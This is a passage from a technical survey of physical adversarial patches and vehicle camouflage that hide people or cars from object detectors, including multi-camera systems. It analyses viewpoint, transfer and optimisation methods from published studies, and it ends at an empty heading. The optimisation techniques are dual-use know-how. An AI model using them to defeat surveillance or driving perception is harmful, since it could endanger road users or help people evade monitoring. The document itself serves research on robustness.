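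Foreshortening also removes detail. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 30 centimetres square at a distance of 15 metres covers 20 by 20 pixels from the front and 10 by 20 at 60 degrees. A stripe 2 centimetres wide shrinks from 1.3 pixels to 0.7, so neighbouring stripes blend into one colour. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, describe the same blending when a patch moves further away. The camera averages adjacent colours, so the fine pattern disappears and the attack weakens. In the physical tests of *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision on patched scenes rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew to 9 metres. The patches also weakened in brighter light. Cameras on opposite sides of a person often differ in both distance and lighting,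 since one may be nearer and may see the patch in sun while the other sees it in shade.

A passer-by or the wearer's own arm may hide the patch from one camera but leave the head and legs visible, which can be enough for a detection. A camera behind the wearer cannot see a patch on the chest at all. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdvTiles* that patches work poorly under changes of viewpoint because they cover only a small part of the body. *UV-Attack* (2025) reports that three attacks using a single patch on a T-shirt became significantly less effective when the viewpoint changed. Patterned clothing reduces the problem but does not remove it. According to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), such clothing fooled detectors more often from the front or back than from the side, possibly because the side shows less of the pattern.

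### The first dedicated study

In *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting*, Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues (2021) measured how well a patch made for one camera works in others, two years before they attacked a whole multi-view detector. They knew of no earlier extensive study of the question. They attacked YOLOv2, a single-image detector that was already several generations old, using an existing method for hiding people. The method adjusts the patch to lower the highest objectness score in the image. An objectness score is the detector's confidence that a location contains an object.

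The patch was pasted onto people in one camera's images, the reference view, and a homography mapped it into the other views. A homography between two images has eight unknowns, and each pair of matching points supplies two equations, so four pairs are enough to find it. YOLOv2 was then run on each view separately.

In the Wildtrack experiments, each person had one patch on the front and another on the back. The seven cameras were split into two groups to match the two patches, with the opposing cameras 1 and 5 as reference views. Recall counts only people who appear in both the reference view and the view under test.

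| View | Clean recall | Recall with patch | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | 17.35% | 1.04% | 94% |
| 4 | 30.28% | 15.86% | 48% |
| 6 | 7.56% | 4.03% | 47% |
| 7 | 44.22% | 6.97% | 84% |
| 5 (reference) | 43.37% | 9.72% | 78% |
| 2 | 22.97% | 20.85% | 9% |
| 3 | 24.59% | 10.28% | 58% |

The patch removed more than three quarters of the detections in view 5, the reference view for that group, but had almost no effect in view 2, where the relative fall was about an eighth as large. Tarchoun and colleagues say the patch lost up to half its effectiveness on Wildtrack. That fits views 4 and 6 but understates the loss in view 2.

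These figures are hard to interpret because YOLOv2 had low recall even without a patch, missing more than half the people in every view and 92% of them in view 6. The people it did find were probably the nearest and clearest, and may not have been the same people in each camera. The ranking of the views also depends on the measure. View 1 had the largest relative fall in recall, but it lost only 16 percentage points, while view 7 lost 37. Distance and crowding also differ between the cameras, so the table cannot isolate the effect of angle.

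### Eighteen people from seven angles

To isolate the effect of viewing angle, Tarchoun and colleagues photographed 18 people from seven angles and at two distances, producing a dataset of 252 images called LATIS-MVAPE. YOLOv2 detected everyone in the clean photographs, so any missed detection was due to the patch. They trained one patch on the reference view at 90 degrees and a second on both the reference and 60-degree views. They again added the patches digitally, but computed each homography from 18 hand-picked pairs of points.

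| Angle | Recall, patch trained at 90° | Recall, patch trained at 90° and 60° |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 71% | 65% |
| 30° | 75% | 72% |
| 60° | 92% | 100% |
| 90° (reference) | 39% | 28% |
| 120° | 93% | 96% |
| 150° | 93% | 82% |
| 175° | 83% | 83% |

The first patch hid 61% of people in the reference view and at most 29% in any other. The second hid a larger share in the reference view but nobody at 60 degrees, even though it had extra training at that angle.

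That odd result comes from very few photographs. Eighteen people at two distances make 36 images per angle, and the percentages at 60 degrees correspond to 33 detections with the first patch and 36 with the second. The patches therefore differed on three images. If they were equally good at this angle, all three differences would still favour the same patch one time in four. The figures do not show that the extra training did harm, but they show no sign that it helped.

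One possible reason is a mismatch between training and testing. Tarchoun and colleagues recommend preparing a patch for other angles by adding either geometric transformations or images from several views to the training. The second patch seems to have had only the added images. If so, training used an undistorted patch on people photographed at 60 degrees, while the test used a distorted one. Another possibility is that the total loss was easier to lower by improving the attack in the reference view, where recall did fall by 11 points. Later attacks that train across viewpoints apply the distortion during training.

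The results also do not follow the cosine rule. The paper does not define its angles, but 90 degrees is probably the front view, which would put the 60-degree camera 30 degrees from the patch's normal. The patch should keep 87% of its width there, yet the first patch hid only 8% of people. From the 5-degree camera it should keep only 9% of its width, yet it hid 29%. Recall also differs between mirrored angles, at 75% for 30 degrees and 93% for 150. Near a side view, the warped patch may have covered much of a narrow silhouette, or the hand-picked points may have fitted a rounded body badly. The study also had no plain patch of the same size as a control. It is good evidence that a patch can lose most of its effect when the view changes, but it does not reliably show how the loss grows with angle.

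### How far a warped image can be trusted

A homography assumes a flat surface, but a chest is not flat, and clothing folds as its wearer walks. For Wildtrack, Tarchoun and colleagues describe one transformation for each pair of frames, but the chests of twenty people facing different ways cannot all lie in one plane. The digital patch also isn't subject to the printing, lighting changes and loss of focus that would affect a real one.

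In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) compared photographs of printed patches with flat digital warps of the same patches. They attached the printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a book and a laptop, and took about 300 photographs of each object. They then warped the patches digitally to match the camera positions. The target was an image classifier, which names the object in an image without locating it, and an attack succeeded if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

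| Distance | Angle from the front | Success in photographs | Success predicted by flat warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% |

In close, oblique views, the warped patch appeared to work more than half the time, but the real one almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang explain that warping preserves a front-facing appearance that a patch on a real surface loses. In the other rows, warping underestimated the attack by 11 to 16 points. Because warping overestimates the attack in some views and underestimates it in others, no fixed correction would convert Tarchoun and colleagues' recall figures into figures for a physical patch. The size of the error may also differ for pedestrians, since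 this test used rigid objects and a classifier.

### Measurements on newer detectors

Studies from 2025 and 2026 agree that viewpoint matters, but few measure how well a patch hides people from a current detector at each angle. Many physical tests cover a narrow range of angles. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tested a printed patch from straight ahead and from 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination of angle and distance. It worked best from straight ahead. At 30 degrees a patch looks only 13% narrower, and the camera was never more than 1.5 metres away, so the test provides little evidence of how the patch would work against a surveillance camera across a courtyard. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in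 Autonomous Driving*, claim that their patch is robust to viewpoint based on example photographs, but don't report success rates by angle.

Bagley and colleagues ran a better controlled experiment. They showed patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, which kept pose and position constant, and moved the camera up to 45 degrees to each side. The results only roughly matched their expectation that the attack would be strongest from the front and weaken steadily towards the sides, and some patches still had an effect at 45 degrees. But the target was again YOLOv2, and when they tried the same patches physically on newer detectors, the effect was too weak to report.

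For newer detectors, the most detailed angle tests use objects other than people. Yuan and Zhang placed patches in three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes and rendered them from many camera positions, with YOLOv8 and RT-DETR as targets. They measured each patch's effect as the percentage-point increase in objects the detector missed. This effect weakened as the camera moved away from the training view, and the pattern differed between the two detectors. In street scenes, the weakening was asymmetric because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. The reconstructions are more trustworthy than flat warping, with success rates within about 5 percentage points of those in real photographs at distances under 3 metres.

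In *AngleRoCL*, Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied creation, using printed patterns that detectors mistake for stop signs. They photographed the patterns from 15 angles, up to 70 degrees to either side. One set of patterns, which had no training for angle, succeeded in 56% of cases against RT-DETR, 22% against YOLOv10 and 15% against YOLOv5. The photographs were the same for each detector, which suggests that the range of angles at which a pattern works depends partly on the detector. But these rates are averages over all angles, so a low one could also mean that the pattern was weak from the front. In a separate test, patches that Ji and colleagues optimised pixel by pixel did well at the angles used in training and poorly at others.

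### When every camera has its own detector

Suppose each camera runs a separate detector, and the system reports a person whom any one of them finds. To hide, the person must escape every camera at the same moment. (Detectors that fuse features make one decision from all the views, so this calculation does not apply to them.)

If three cameras each miss the person 80% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss is

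$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.512$$

or 51%. If the failures always coincide, it is 80%. It can also be lower than 51%. Each camera finds the person 20% of the time, and if no two of them ever do so at once, at least one camera succeeds 60% of the time and the attack only 40%. The same success rate in each view is therefore compatible with anything from 40% to 80% overall.

For two cameras with the same miss rate $p$, the correlation $\rho$ between their failures gives the exact figure:

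$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each of two cameras misses the person wearing the patch with probability $p = 0.8$, both miss them 64% of the time when the failures are independent and 72% of the time when the failures have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation rises when the cameras run the same detector, as they usually do, because a pattern that exploits one of its weaknesses can work in all of them. It also rises in dense crowds, where a person is hard to see from any angle. A patch on the chest lowers the correlation when two cameras face each other, because turning it towards one camera turns it away from the other.

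However correlated the cameras' misses are, the chance that all of them miss a person is never higher than the lowest miss rate among them, which is why Tarchoun and colleagues conclude that a patch is only as strong as its weakest view. In their results, the patch trained on the reference view alone hides 25%, 8% and 61% of people at 30, 60 and 90 degrees. It would therefore hide at most 8% of people from a system with cameras at all three angles, and about 1% if failures are independent. The other patch is stronger at 30 and 90 degrees, but it hides nobody at 60 degrees, so it would hide nobody from the system.

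A different merging rule can reverse the effect of correlation. If the system reports a person only when at least two of the three cameras agree, which reduces false alarms, the attacker needs two misses. If each camera misses the person 80% of the time, the attack succeeds about 90% of the time when the failures are independent, but only 80% of the time when they coincide.

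## Training one pattern to work from many viewpoints

The patches that Tarchoun and colleagues made for one camera lost much of their effect when viewed from other cameras. An attacker can reduce that loss by training the pattern on many viewpoints. In published tests, patterns trained this way work well against the detector used in training but often do much worse against a different one, so transfer across views does not guarantee transfer across detectors.

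### Optimising for the average view

Nearly all of these attacks use expectation over transformation, a method that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018. At each training step, the attacker's program draws random viewing conditions $c$, such as a camera direction, a distance and a level of light. It produces an image of the pattern under those conditions, runs the detector on it and adjusts the pattern. Over many steps, this approaches a solution to

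$$\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\ell(T, c)\big]$$

where $T$ is the pattern, $C$ is the range of conditions and $\ell$ is a loss that is low when the attack succeeds. In a hiding attack, $\ell$ can be the detector's confidence in the real object. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the conditions, which the program estimates from a small batch at a time.

How well a pattern works from a given viewpoint depends on the range of viewpoints used in training. There is no particular reason to expect a pattern trained on views up to 20 degrees from the front to work at 60 degrees. Training on more views therefore mostly widens the range the pattern is optimised for, rather than giving it a general ability to transfer to new views.

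### From stretched pictures to rendered objects

The simplest way to imitate a new viewpoint is to edit a flat picture of the pattern. Răduţoiu and colleagues note that most earlier methods used colour filters and affine transformations, which scale, rotate, shift or slant a picture but always keep parallel lines parallel. In a real camera image, parallel lines can converge. Suppose a sign 60 centimetres wide stands one metre from the camera and turns by 45 degrees. Its near edge is then 0.79 metres away and its far edge 1.21 metres, so the near edge looks 54% taller, which no affine transformation can reproduce. At 15 metres the difference is only 3%, so affine editing is a fair substitute for perspective when a flat patch is small and far away.

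A homography gives the correct shape for a flat patch, but not for a car. As a camera moves around a car, the door, bonnet and roof turn by different amounts, and whole panels disappear from view. Editing the finished picture also puts light and shade in the wrong places. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* criticises earlier methods because their edits do not fully account for the object's geometry or how light falls on it.

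Rendering avoids these problems. The attacker starts from a three-dimensional model with the pattern on its surface, and a renderer calculates the image that a camera at a given position would record. Training also requires working backwards from the detector's loss to the colours on the surface, which a differentiable renderer makes possible. Suppose a pixel blends two neighbouring surface points, 70% of one and 30% of the other, and brightening the pixel by one unit lowers the loss by 2. Brightening the first point by one unit then lowers the loss by 1.4, and brightening the second lowers it by 0.6. Points on the far side of the object receive no gradient from that view. *RAUCA* (2024) describes the result as a differentiable path between the vehicle and the detector.

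Attackers without such a renderer needed other methods. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes one early attack that trained a second neural network to imitate the renderer, and another that searched for patterns with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients.

### Three cameras and a false object

Transcender-MC, a method by Răduţoiu and colleagues, uses rendering to create a flat adversarial patch. It extends ShapeShifter, an older method by Chen and colleagues that uses affine transformations. At each step, the program places the patch on a virtual billboard, road sign or barrel and renders the object from three positions in a row, to match three cameras on the front of a car. It then runs YOLOv3 on all three images and adjusts the patch so that YOLOv3 detects the intended false object in each.

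The experimenters showed the finished patches on a screen in front of three real cameras 70 centimetres apart. All three ran YOLOv3, the same detector as in training, so the experiment did not test whether the patches transfer to other models. The false object was a person, a car, a stop sign or a traffic light, and a score above 0.5 counted as fooling a camera.

| Share of patches | ShapeShifter | Transcender-MC |
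|---|---|---|
| Fooled at least one camera | 51% | 71% |
| Fooled all three | 22% | 33% |
| Fooled all three, among those that fooled at least one | 43% | 46% |

The last row, calculated from the other two, shows that patches that worked at all were only slightly more likely to fool all three cameras under the new method. Most of the improvement came from fewer complete failures. A version that rendered objects but used only one view per step fooled all three cameras in 26% of cases, so the three-view training accounts for about 7 of the 11 points gained.

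Transcender-MC's advantage also depended on the false object. ShapeShifter almost never fooled all three cameras with a stop sign or traffic light, while Transcender-MC did so much more often. The two methods had similar rates for cars, and ShapeShifter fooled all three cameras more often for people. An attacker would pick the best patch rather than an average one, and the best fifth of ShapeShifter's car patches averaged 7.34 out of 9 on the multi-camera score, compared with 6.39 for Transcender-MC's.

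Răduţoiu and colleagues then made the test harder by rendering the patches on objects rotated by small random angles and showing those images on the screen. On a flat billboard, the share of ShapeShifter patches that fooled all three cameras fell from 48% to 3% for people and from 37% to 7% for cars. The table compares the two methods on the billboard, one of Transcender-MC's training objects, and on a T-shirt that was not used in its training.

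| False object | Billboard, ShapeShifter | Billboard, Transcender-MC | T-shirt, ShapeShifter | T-shirt, Transcender-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3% | 22% | 3.9% | 15% |
| Car | 7% | 7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Stop sign | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Traffic light | 0% | 2% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

Transcender-MC did better on the billboard for every class except cars, where the two tied. On the T-shirt, it did slightly worse for cars and traffic lights. But its average rate over the four classes also fell sharply in the harder test, from 33% to about 9% on the billboard and 5% on the T-shirt.

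Răduţoiu and colleagues attribute ShapeShifter's drop in effectiveness to the rotation, since a billboard does not bend the patch. The patch may also have appeared smaller on the screen as part of a rendered object, which would weaken either method. Each picture showed the billboard from a single viewpoint, so the three cameras captured a flat picture from different angles rather than the billboard itself.

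The geometry also differs from that of a road. From two metres away, the outer cameras view the screen at 19 degrees from head-on. If a sign is 20 metres ahead of a car, cameras 70 centimetres apart view it from directions only 2 degrees apart, so their views are nearly identical. The attacker's main difficulty is then the distance.

### Covering the whole vehicle

Even a well-trained patch fails when it faces away from the camera, so attacks on vehicle detectors moved to camouflage, a pattern that covers most or all of the bodywork. Later studies use three of these methods for comparison. FCA (2022) optimised a full-coverage texture through a neural renderer. DTA (2022) used a renderer that reproduces effects such as shadows, and ACTIVE (2023) improved how the pattern wraps around the body and made its colours closer to the background.

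In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with RAUCA and their own in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They circled the car with a camera at eight elevations and ran YOLOv3 on each image. The table gives the AP for the car, in per cent, at an IoU of 0.5. A lower AP means a stronger hiding attack.

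| Texture | 0° (level with the car) | 5° | 30° | 60° | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 97.6 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 45.3 | 90.2 |
| FCA | 93.4 | 73.5 | 39.8 | 3.3 | 52.6 |
| DTA | 76.8 | 64.1 | 56.9 | 0.6 | 54.5 |
| ACTIVE | 65.2 | 66.3 | 19.3 | 0 | 32.2 |
| RAUCA | 38.7 | 23.2 | 13.8 | 0 | 13.2 |
| Liang and colleagues | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

The means make the attacks look stronger than they are. At 60 degrees YOLOv3 found the normal car less than half as reliably as from the side, so part of the low AP there comes from the detector's own weakness. A camera on another vehicle sees the car from close to 0 degrees, where FCA hardly affected detection. Liang and colleagues explain that the camouflage does not cover the wheels and tyres, which remain strong clues in low views. In their tests, a printed texture on a 1:24 model car was also less effective at low angles.

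These tests run a detector on one image at a time, so they do not measure how likely several cameras are to miss the car at the same moment. They also involve little view transfer in the strict sense, because the training images already came from many directions and distances.

### When two views want opposite changes

Averaging over views has a cost when the views conflict. Take two spots on a car that two cameras both see, and suppose the attacker can adjust only their brightness. The change that lowers the loss fastest is $(3, 1)$ in the first view and $(-2, 1)$ in the second. In other words, the first view calls for a much brighter first spot, the second view calls for a darker one, and both call for a slightly brighter second spot. The average is

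$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(3, 1) + (-2, 1)\big] = (0.5,\, 1)$$

The two large changes to the first spot, $3$ and $-2$, nearly cancel in the average. For a small step, the benefit to each view is the dot product of the step with that view's preferred change. This is $0.5 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 2.5$ for the first view and $0.5 \times (-2) + 1 \times 1 = 0$ for the second, so the second view gains nothing even though the average weights both views equally.

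With weights of 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the step becomes $(0, 1)$ and each view gains 1. *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents GRAC, a method that searches for suitable weights. The procedure in the paper's supplement starts with equal weights, applies the combined change to a trial copy of the texture and runs the detector on every view in the batch. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the losses, repeats this several times, and only then changes the real texture.

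GRAC lowers the sum, so it does not guarantee that every view improves. If the two vectors described the losses exactly, the total gain would be five times the weight on the first view, whatever the weight on the second, and the procedure would favour the first view even as the second got worse. In practice, a loss flattens out once the detector no longer finds the car. That leaves little to gain in that view, so the weights can shift towards harder ones.

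The other method by Liang and colleagues, whose results are in the table above, handles the conflict by ranking the views by loss and leaving the hardest view's gradient unchanged. It then removes from each other view's gradient the part that points along or against the gradients already processed. If the second view is harder, its gradient $(-2, 1)$ stays the same and the first view's $(3, 1)$ becomes $(1, 2)$, which is at right angles to $(-2, 1)$.

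| How the two changes are combined | Resulting step | Gain in first view | Gain in second view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 0 |
| Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Right angles, second view first | (−0.5, 1.5) | 0 | 2.5 |

The right-angle rule protects the hardest view from cancellation, but the other view now gains nothing.

In the ablation by Liang and colleagues, which tests each part of the method separately, conflicts between views limited the attack, but uneven sampling of the texture limited it more. A distant car covers few pixels, so its rendering samples only scattered points of the texture and leaves those in between unchanged. The basic attack left YOLOv3 with an AP of 11.8%. Resolving the conflicts lowered AP to 8.6%, while copying each gradient to nearby points that the rendering skipped lowered it to 3.5%. Both fixes together lowered it to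 2.2%.

*Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion* reports an average recall across five lighting conditions of 6.0% with GRAC, 18.6% with RAUCA and 89.5% with normal paint. GRAC also simulates lighting and smooths the texture, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reweighting. In the later R-PGA tests, which cover a different range of views, GRAC's lead over RAUCA was much smaller, with an AP of 15.2% against 18.7% on YOLOv3.

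### The views that an average neglects

Even when viewpoints don't directly conflict, a pattern that works well on average can fail from one of them. Suppose one pattern reduces a detector's confidence in a car to 0 from nine directions but leaves it at 0.9 from a tenth, while a second pattern reduces it to 0.2 from all ten. Expectation over transformation would select the first pattern because its average is lower (0.09 rather than 0.2). But with a confidence threshold of 0.4, the detector would still detect the car from the tenth direction if it carried the first pattern, and would miss it from every direction if it carried the second.

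Lou and colleagues found that three earlier methods failed in similar ranges of direction and elevation, which they attribute to the car's shape and the parts without camouflage. Their method, R-PGA, records how difficult each combination of viewing conditions has been and draws the difficult ones more often. They show that this is equivalent to replacing the average with

$$J = \tau \log \sum_i \exp\!\big(\ell_i/\tau\big)$$

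where $\ell_i$ is the loss under condition $i$. When $\tau$ is small, $J$ is close to the largest single loss. At $\tau = 0.1$ it is 0.90 for the first pattern in the example and 0.43 for the second, so the program now prefers the second. At $\tau = 1$ the values are 2.44 and 2.50, and the preference returns to the first. The protection for weak views thus depends on how $\tau$ compares with the scale of the loss.

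### Building the model from photographs

A simulator's car and streets differ from real ones, so a pattern trained on them may exploit details that exist only in the simulation. *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) instead reconstructs the object from photographs. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. A program fits the blobs to the photographs and can then render new views quickly and differentiably.

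A blob's colour can vary with the viewing direction, which helps to reproduce reflections but also lets the optimiser give the car one pattern from the left and another from the right, which no paint could do. The attack would then look successful from many angles without being 3D-consistent. PGA, the method in this paper, therefore changes only the part of the colour that is the same from every direction. It also keeps the blobs close to the car's surface, so that they do not cover one another differently as the camera moves.

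PGA trains the camouflage on one view at a time and moves to the next once the camouflage fools the detector, which keeps easy views from dominating the training. Before each update to the camouflage, it also changes the background to make the car easier to detect, so that the camouflage has to work without a favourable background.

PGA was trained using Faster R-CNN. In simulation, it reduced that detector's AP from 91.3% to 21.0% when the camera was 20 degrees above the horizontal. The AP was 4.6% at 30 degrees and zero at 60 degrees. The tests did not include elevations below 20 degrees, where Liang and colleagues found camouflage to be weakest.

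In the simulated test at 10 metres in sunshine, the AP of Faster R-CNN was 1.4% with PGA and 18.9% with RAUCA. On a printed 1:24 model car photographed from half a metre, equivalent to 12 metres at full size, it was 20.9% with PGA and 28.9% with RAUCA. PGA's advantage therefore shrank from 17.5 percentage points in the simulator to 8 on the model car.

### The same camouflage on another detector

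Changing the detector while keeping the camera positions fixed isolates how well a camouflage transfers between detectors. For each study, the table compares the AP of the detector used to train the camouflage with the AP of the detector that resisted it best. All three results come from simulation.

| Method | Detector used in training, normal paint → camouflage | Most resistant other detector, normal paint → camouflage |
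|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | YOLOv3: 90.2% → 2.2% | PVT: 90.4% → 28.3% |
| PGA, sunny, 10 m | Faster R-CNN: 89.0% → 1.4% | YOLOv5: 91.9% → 45.5% |
| R-PGA | YOLOv3: 52.5% → 2.3% | DINO: 89.9% → 74.2% |

YOLOv3's low starting value in the last row is probably due to the test views, which extend to directly above the car. DINO, a newer detector, still found the camouflaged car well over half the time from the same viewpoints. R-PGA also left GLIP, another newer detector, with an AP of 67.5%, but it lowered the AP of YOLOX, an older design than either, to 3.3%. Success against one unfamiliar detector is therefore weak evidence of success against another. The studies behind all three rows and the work on GRAC share researchers, so they do not independently confirm one another.

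In *PhyCamo*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to improve transfer between models by attacking a detector's internal features as well as its final output. The training is meant to move the features of the camouflaged car away from those of the same car in normal paint and towards those of the scene with no car. Random changes to the images and matching corrections to the features discourage reliance on quirks of a single network.

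Their main paper does not define exactly what counts as a successful attack. The unpainted car already has a "success rate" of 6.7% against YOLOv3 and 14.4% against Faster R-CNN, so the detectors' ordinary misses evidently count as successes.

| Detector tested | Normal paint | Camouflage trained on YOLOv3 | Camouflage trained on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 6.7% | 96.7% | 48.7% |
| YOLOv5 | 0% | 77.6% | 36.7% |
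| Faster R-CNN | 14.4% | 77.8% | 89.9% |
| Mask R-CNN | 11.2% | 69.1% | 83.1% |
| Deformable DETR | 10.0% | 83.8% | 99.9% |

How well camouflage transfers between detectors depends on which one it was trained on and which one it is used against, so a single figure for transferability would hide these differences. Camouflage trained on YOLOv3 worked on Faster R-CNN in 78% of cases, but camouflage trained on Faster R-CNN worked on YOLOv3 in only 49%. The Faster R-CNN camouflage was more successful against Deformable DETR than against Faster R-CNN itself.

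In a physical test on a 1:64 model car, the camouflage trained on YOLOv3 succeeded in 75% of cases against YOLOv3 and 69% against YOLOv5, compared with 53% and 47% for ACTIVE. Zhang and colleagues reproduced only the main loss functions of the earlier methods and ran them all with the same renderer. This allows a fair comparison of the loss functions, but it does not show how the complete published version of ACTIVE would have performed.

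How well adversarial clothing works also depends on the detector. *VFACamou* (2026) trains a garment texture on Faster R-CNN and reports that it works outdoors across poses, angles and distances, but its scores against eight detectors vary widely. In PGA's model-car tests, YOLOv5, which neither camouflage had been trained to fool, had an AP of 50.3% against PGA and 50.7% against RAUCA, so PGA's extra work on viewpoints brought almost no benefit there.

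## Attacks on fixed cameras that merge their views

When each camera has its own detector, an attacker has to fool every camera that can see the target. MVDet and MVDeTr each make a single decision from all their cameras. Clean views can then compensate for an attacked one, but modest damage in several views can also add up in the merged map. In published tests, whether merging helps the defender or the attacker depends mainly on whether the attacker computed the adversarial pattern on the merged detector itself.

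### Patches made for a single image

*Fool the Hydra* first examines whether resistance to patches is a by-product of merging views. Tarchoun and colleagues took existing patches that hide people from single-image detectors and pasted them onto everyone in all seven Wildtrack views, which is far more than a real attacker could arrange. MVDet's MODA fell from 0.873 to 0.783 in one case and to 0.624 in another. In a frame with 20 people, these drops correspond to about two and five extra errors, respectively. MVDeTr's score hardly changed. The damage to MVDet was smaller when only some of the views contained patches.

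In the 2021 study, a patch trained on YOLOv2 removed 94% of that detector's correct detections in one Wildtrack view. MVDet, which merges views, held up better, but this may be partly because the patches used against it were made for other detectors. Patterns often lose much of their effect on an unfamiliar detector, even when the cameras stay where they are. The patches were also made for single views, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of merging views from the effect of changing the detector.

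### Twelve views of one object

An earlier experiment comes closer to separating the two causes, though it used classifiers instead of detectors. Sun and Sun (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks for Multi-view Deep Models*, attacked a multi-view convolutional network (MVCNN) that classifies a three-dimensional shape from twelve images, rendered at every 30 degrees around it. MVCNN passes each image through the convolutional layers of VGG11, a standard image network, then keeps the largest value of each feature across the twelve images and classifies the result. For comparison, Sun and Sun trained twelve single-view VGG11 networks, one for each camera position.

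The attacks made faint changes to every pixel. Sun and Sun either computed the changes on the single-view networks and fed the altered pictures to MVCNN, or computed them on MVCNN itself, using the gradient of its loss with respect to each picture. The ranges in the table cover three standard methods of computing such changes.

| Target | Pictures altered | Network used to compute the changes | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
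|---|---|---|---|
| Single-view networks | The only one | The target itself | 58 to 67 |
| MVCNN | 1 of 12 | A single-view network | 0.4 at most |
| MVCNN | 1 of 12 | MVCNN | 1.0 at most |
| MVCNN | All 12 | The single-view networks | 28 to 31 |
| MVCNN | All 12 | MVCNN | 62 to 63 |

Altering one picture did almost nothing, even when the attacker knew MVCNN completely. With one method, the losses from attacking each picture alone add up to 7 points, but attacking all twelve together caused a loss of 62 points. Attacking seven of the more important pictures caused a loss of at least 20. The loss therefore grows slowly while many clean views remain, then steeply once they run out.

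Sun and Sun conclude that multi-view models are more robust than single-view ones. Their table supports this for an attacker who can alter only some of the views or has to compute the changes on other networks. But an attacker who knows the merged model and can alter every view causes a loss of 62 points, which is as large as the losses of the single-view networks, though this requires altering twelve pictures.

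Cameras in a courtyard are harder to defend. MVCNN's twelve pictures all show the whole object unobstructed, whereas on average fewer than four Wildtrack cameras cover any given spot, and other people often block some of those. Losing one view therefore matters more in the courtyard. The changes to the pictures were also faint, and a patch of unlimited contrast might produce a response strong enough to set MVCNN's maximum by itself.

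### One loss for all seven cameras

Tarchoun and colleagues then gave their attacker full knowledge of MVDet, including its two-part training loss. For $N$ cameras, the attack raises

$$L = L_{\text{ground}} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n$$

where $L_{\text{ground}}$ is the part for the merged map, $L_n$ is the part for camera $n$'s own image, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

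Suppose the woman in the courtyard, in plain sight of two cameras, wears the patch. $L_{\text{ground}}$ depends on the score in the cell under her feet, and the program can trace that score back through the merging, the projection and the image network to get a gradient for every pixel under each copy of the patch. The two cameras see the patch at different sizes, so the program has to resample each gradient onto the patch's own grid before combining them. With $M$ copies across all views, the update is

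$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} g_j$$

where $\delta$ is the patch, $g_j$ is the resampled gradient from copy $j$, and $\eta$ is the step size.

A Wildtrack frame has about 20 people, and each spot is in range of 3.74 cameras on average, so one frame can contain around 75 copies of the patch. Every copy has the same weight in the average, so a camera that sees 15 people influences the patch three times as much as one that sees 5.

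A simplified detector shows what the attacker gains from a shared loss. Suppose each of the two cameras contributes 0.35 to the score in the woman's cell, and the detector reports her if the total is at least 0.4. A patch that removes 80% of the first camera's contribution and none of the second's leaves 0.07 + 0.35 = 0.42, so the detector still finds her. A patch that removes only 45% of each contribution leaves 0.385, so the detector misses her. MVDet's three convolutional layers do something more complicated than addition, but an attacker who follows the gradients of the merged loss will find this kind of shared weakness if it exists, which is impossible with a loss computed on one image.

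| Patch on everyone in all seven views | MVDet's MODA | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.873 | |
| Made for single-image detectors | 0.783 and 0.624 | 10% and 29% |
| Optimised on MVDet | 0.229 | 74% |

MVDet finds 18 to 19 out of 20 people on clean images, but 5 to 6 with this patch. The recall results showed that the patch works almost entirely by hiding people.

The figure of 0.229 is for a courtyard where everybody wears the same pattern. It does not predict how well one wearer could hide among people in ordinary clothes, which is the more likely situation. The pattern would then appear on one person instead of 75, and the features around that person would be mostly unaffected by it.

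The patch that badly degraded MVDet did not transfer to MVDeTr. The two detectors differ mainly in how they merge the projected features, but they also have different weights because they were trained separately. Either difference could explain why the patch failed. Testing it on a second copy of MVDet, trained from a different random initialisation, would show whether different weights alone are enough to stop it.

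### Scattering the attention of MVDeTr

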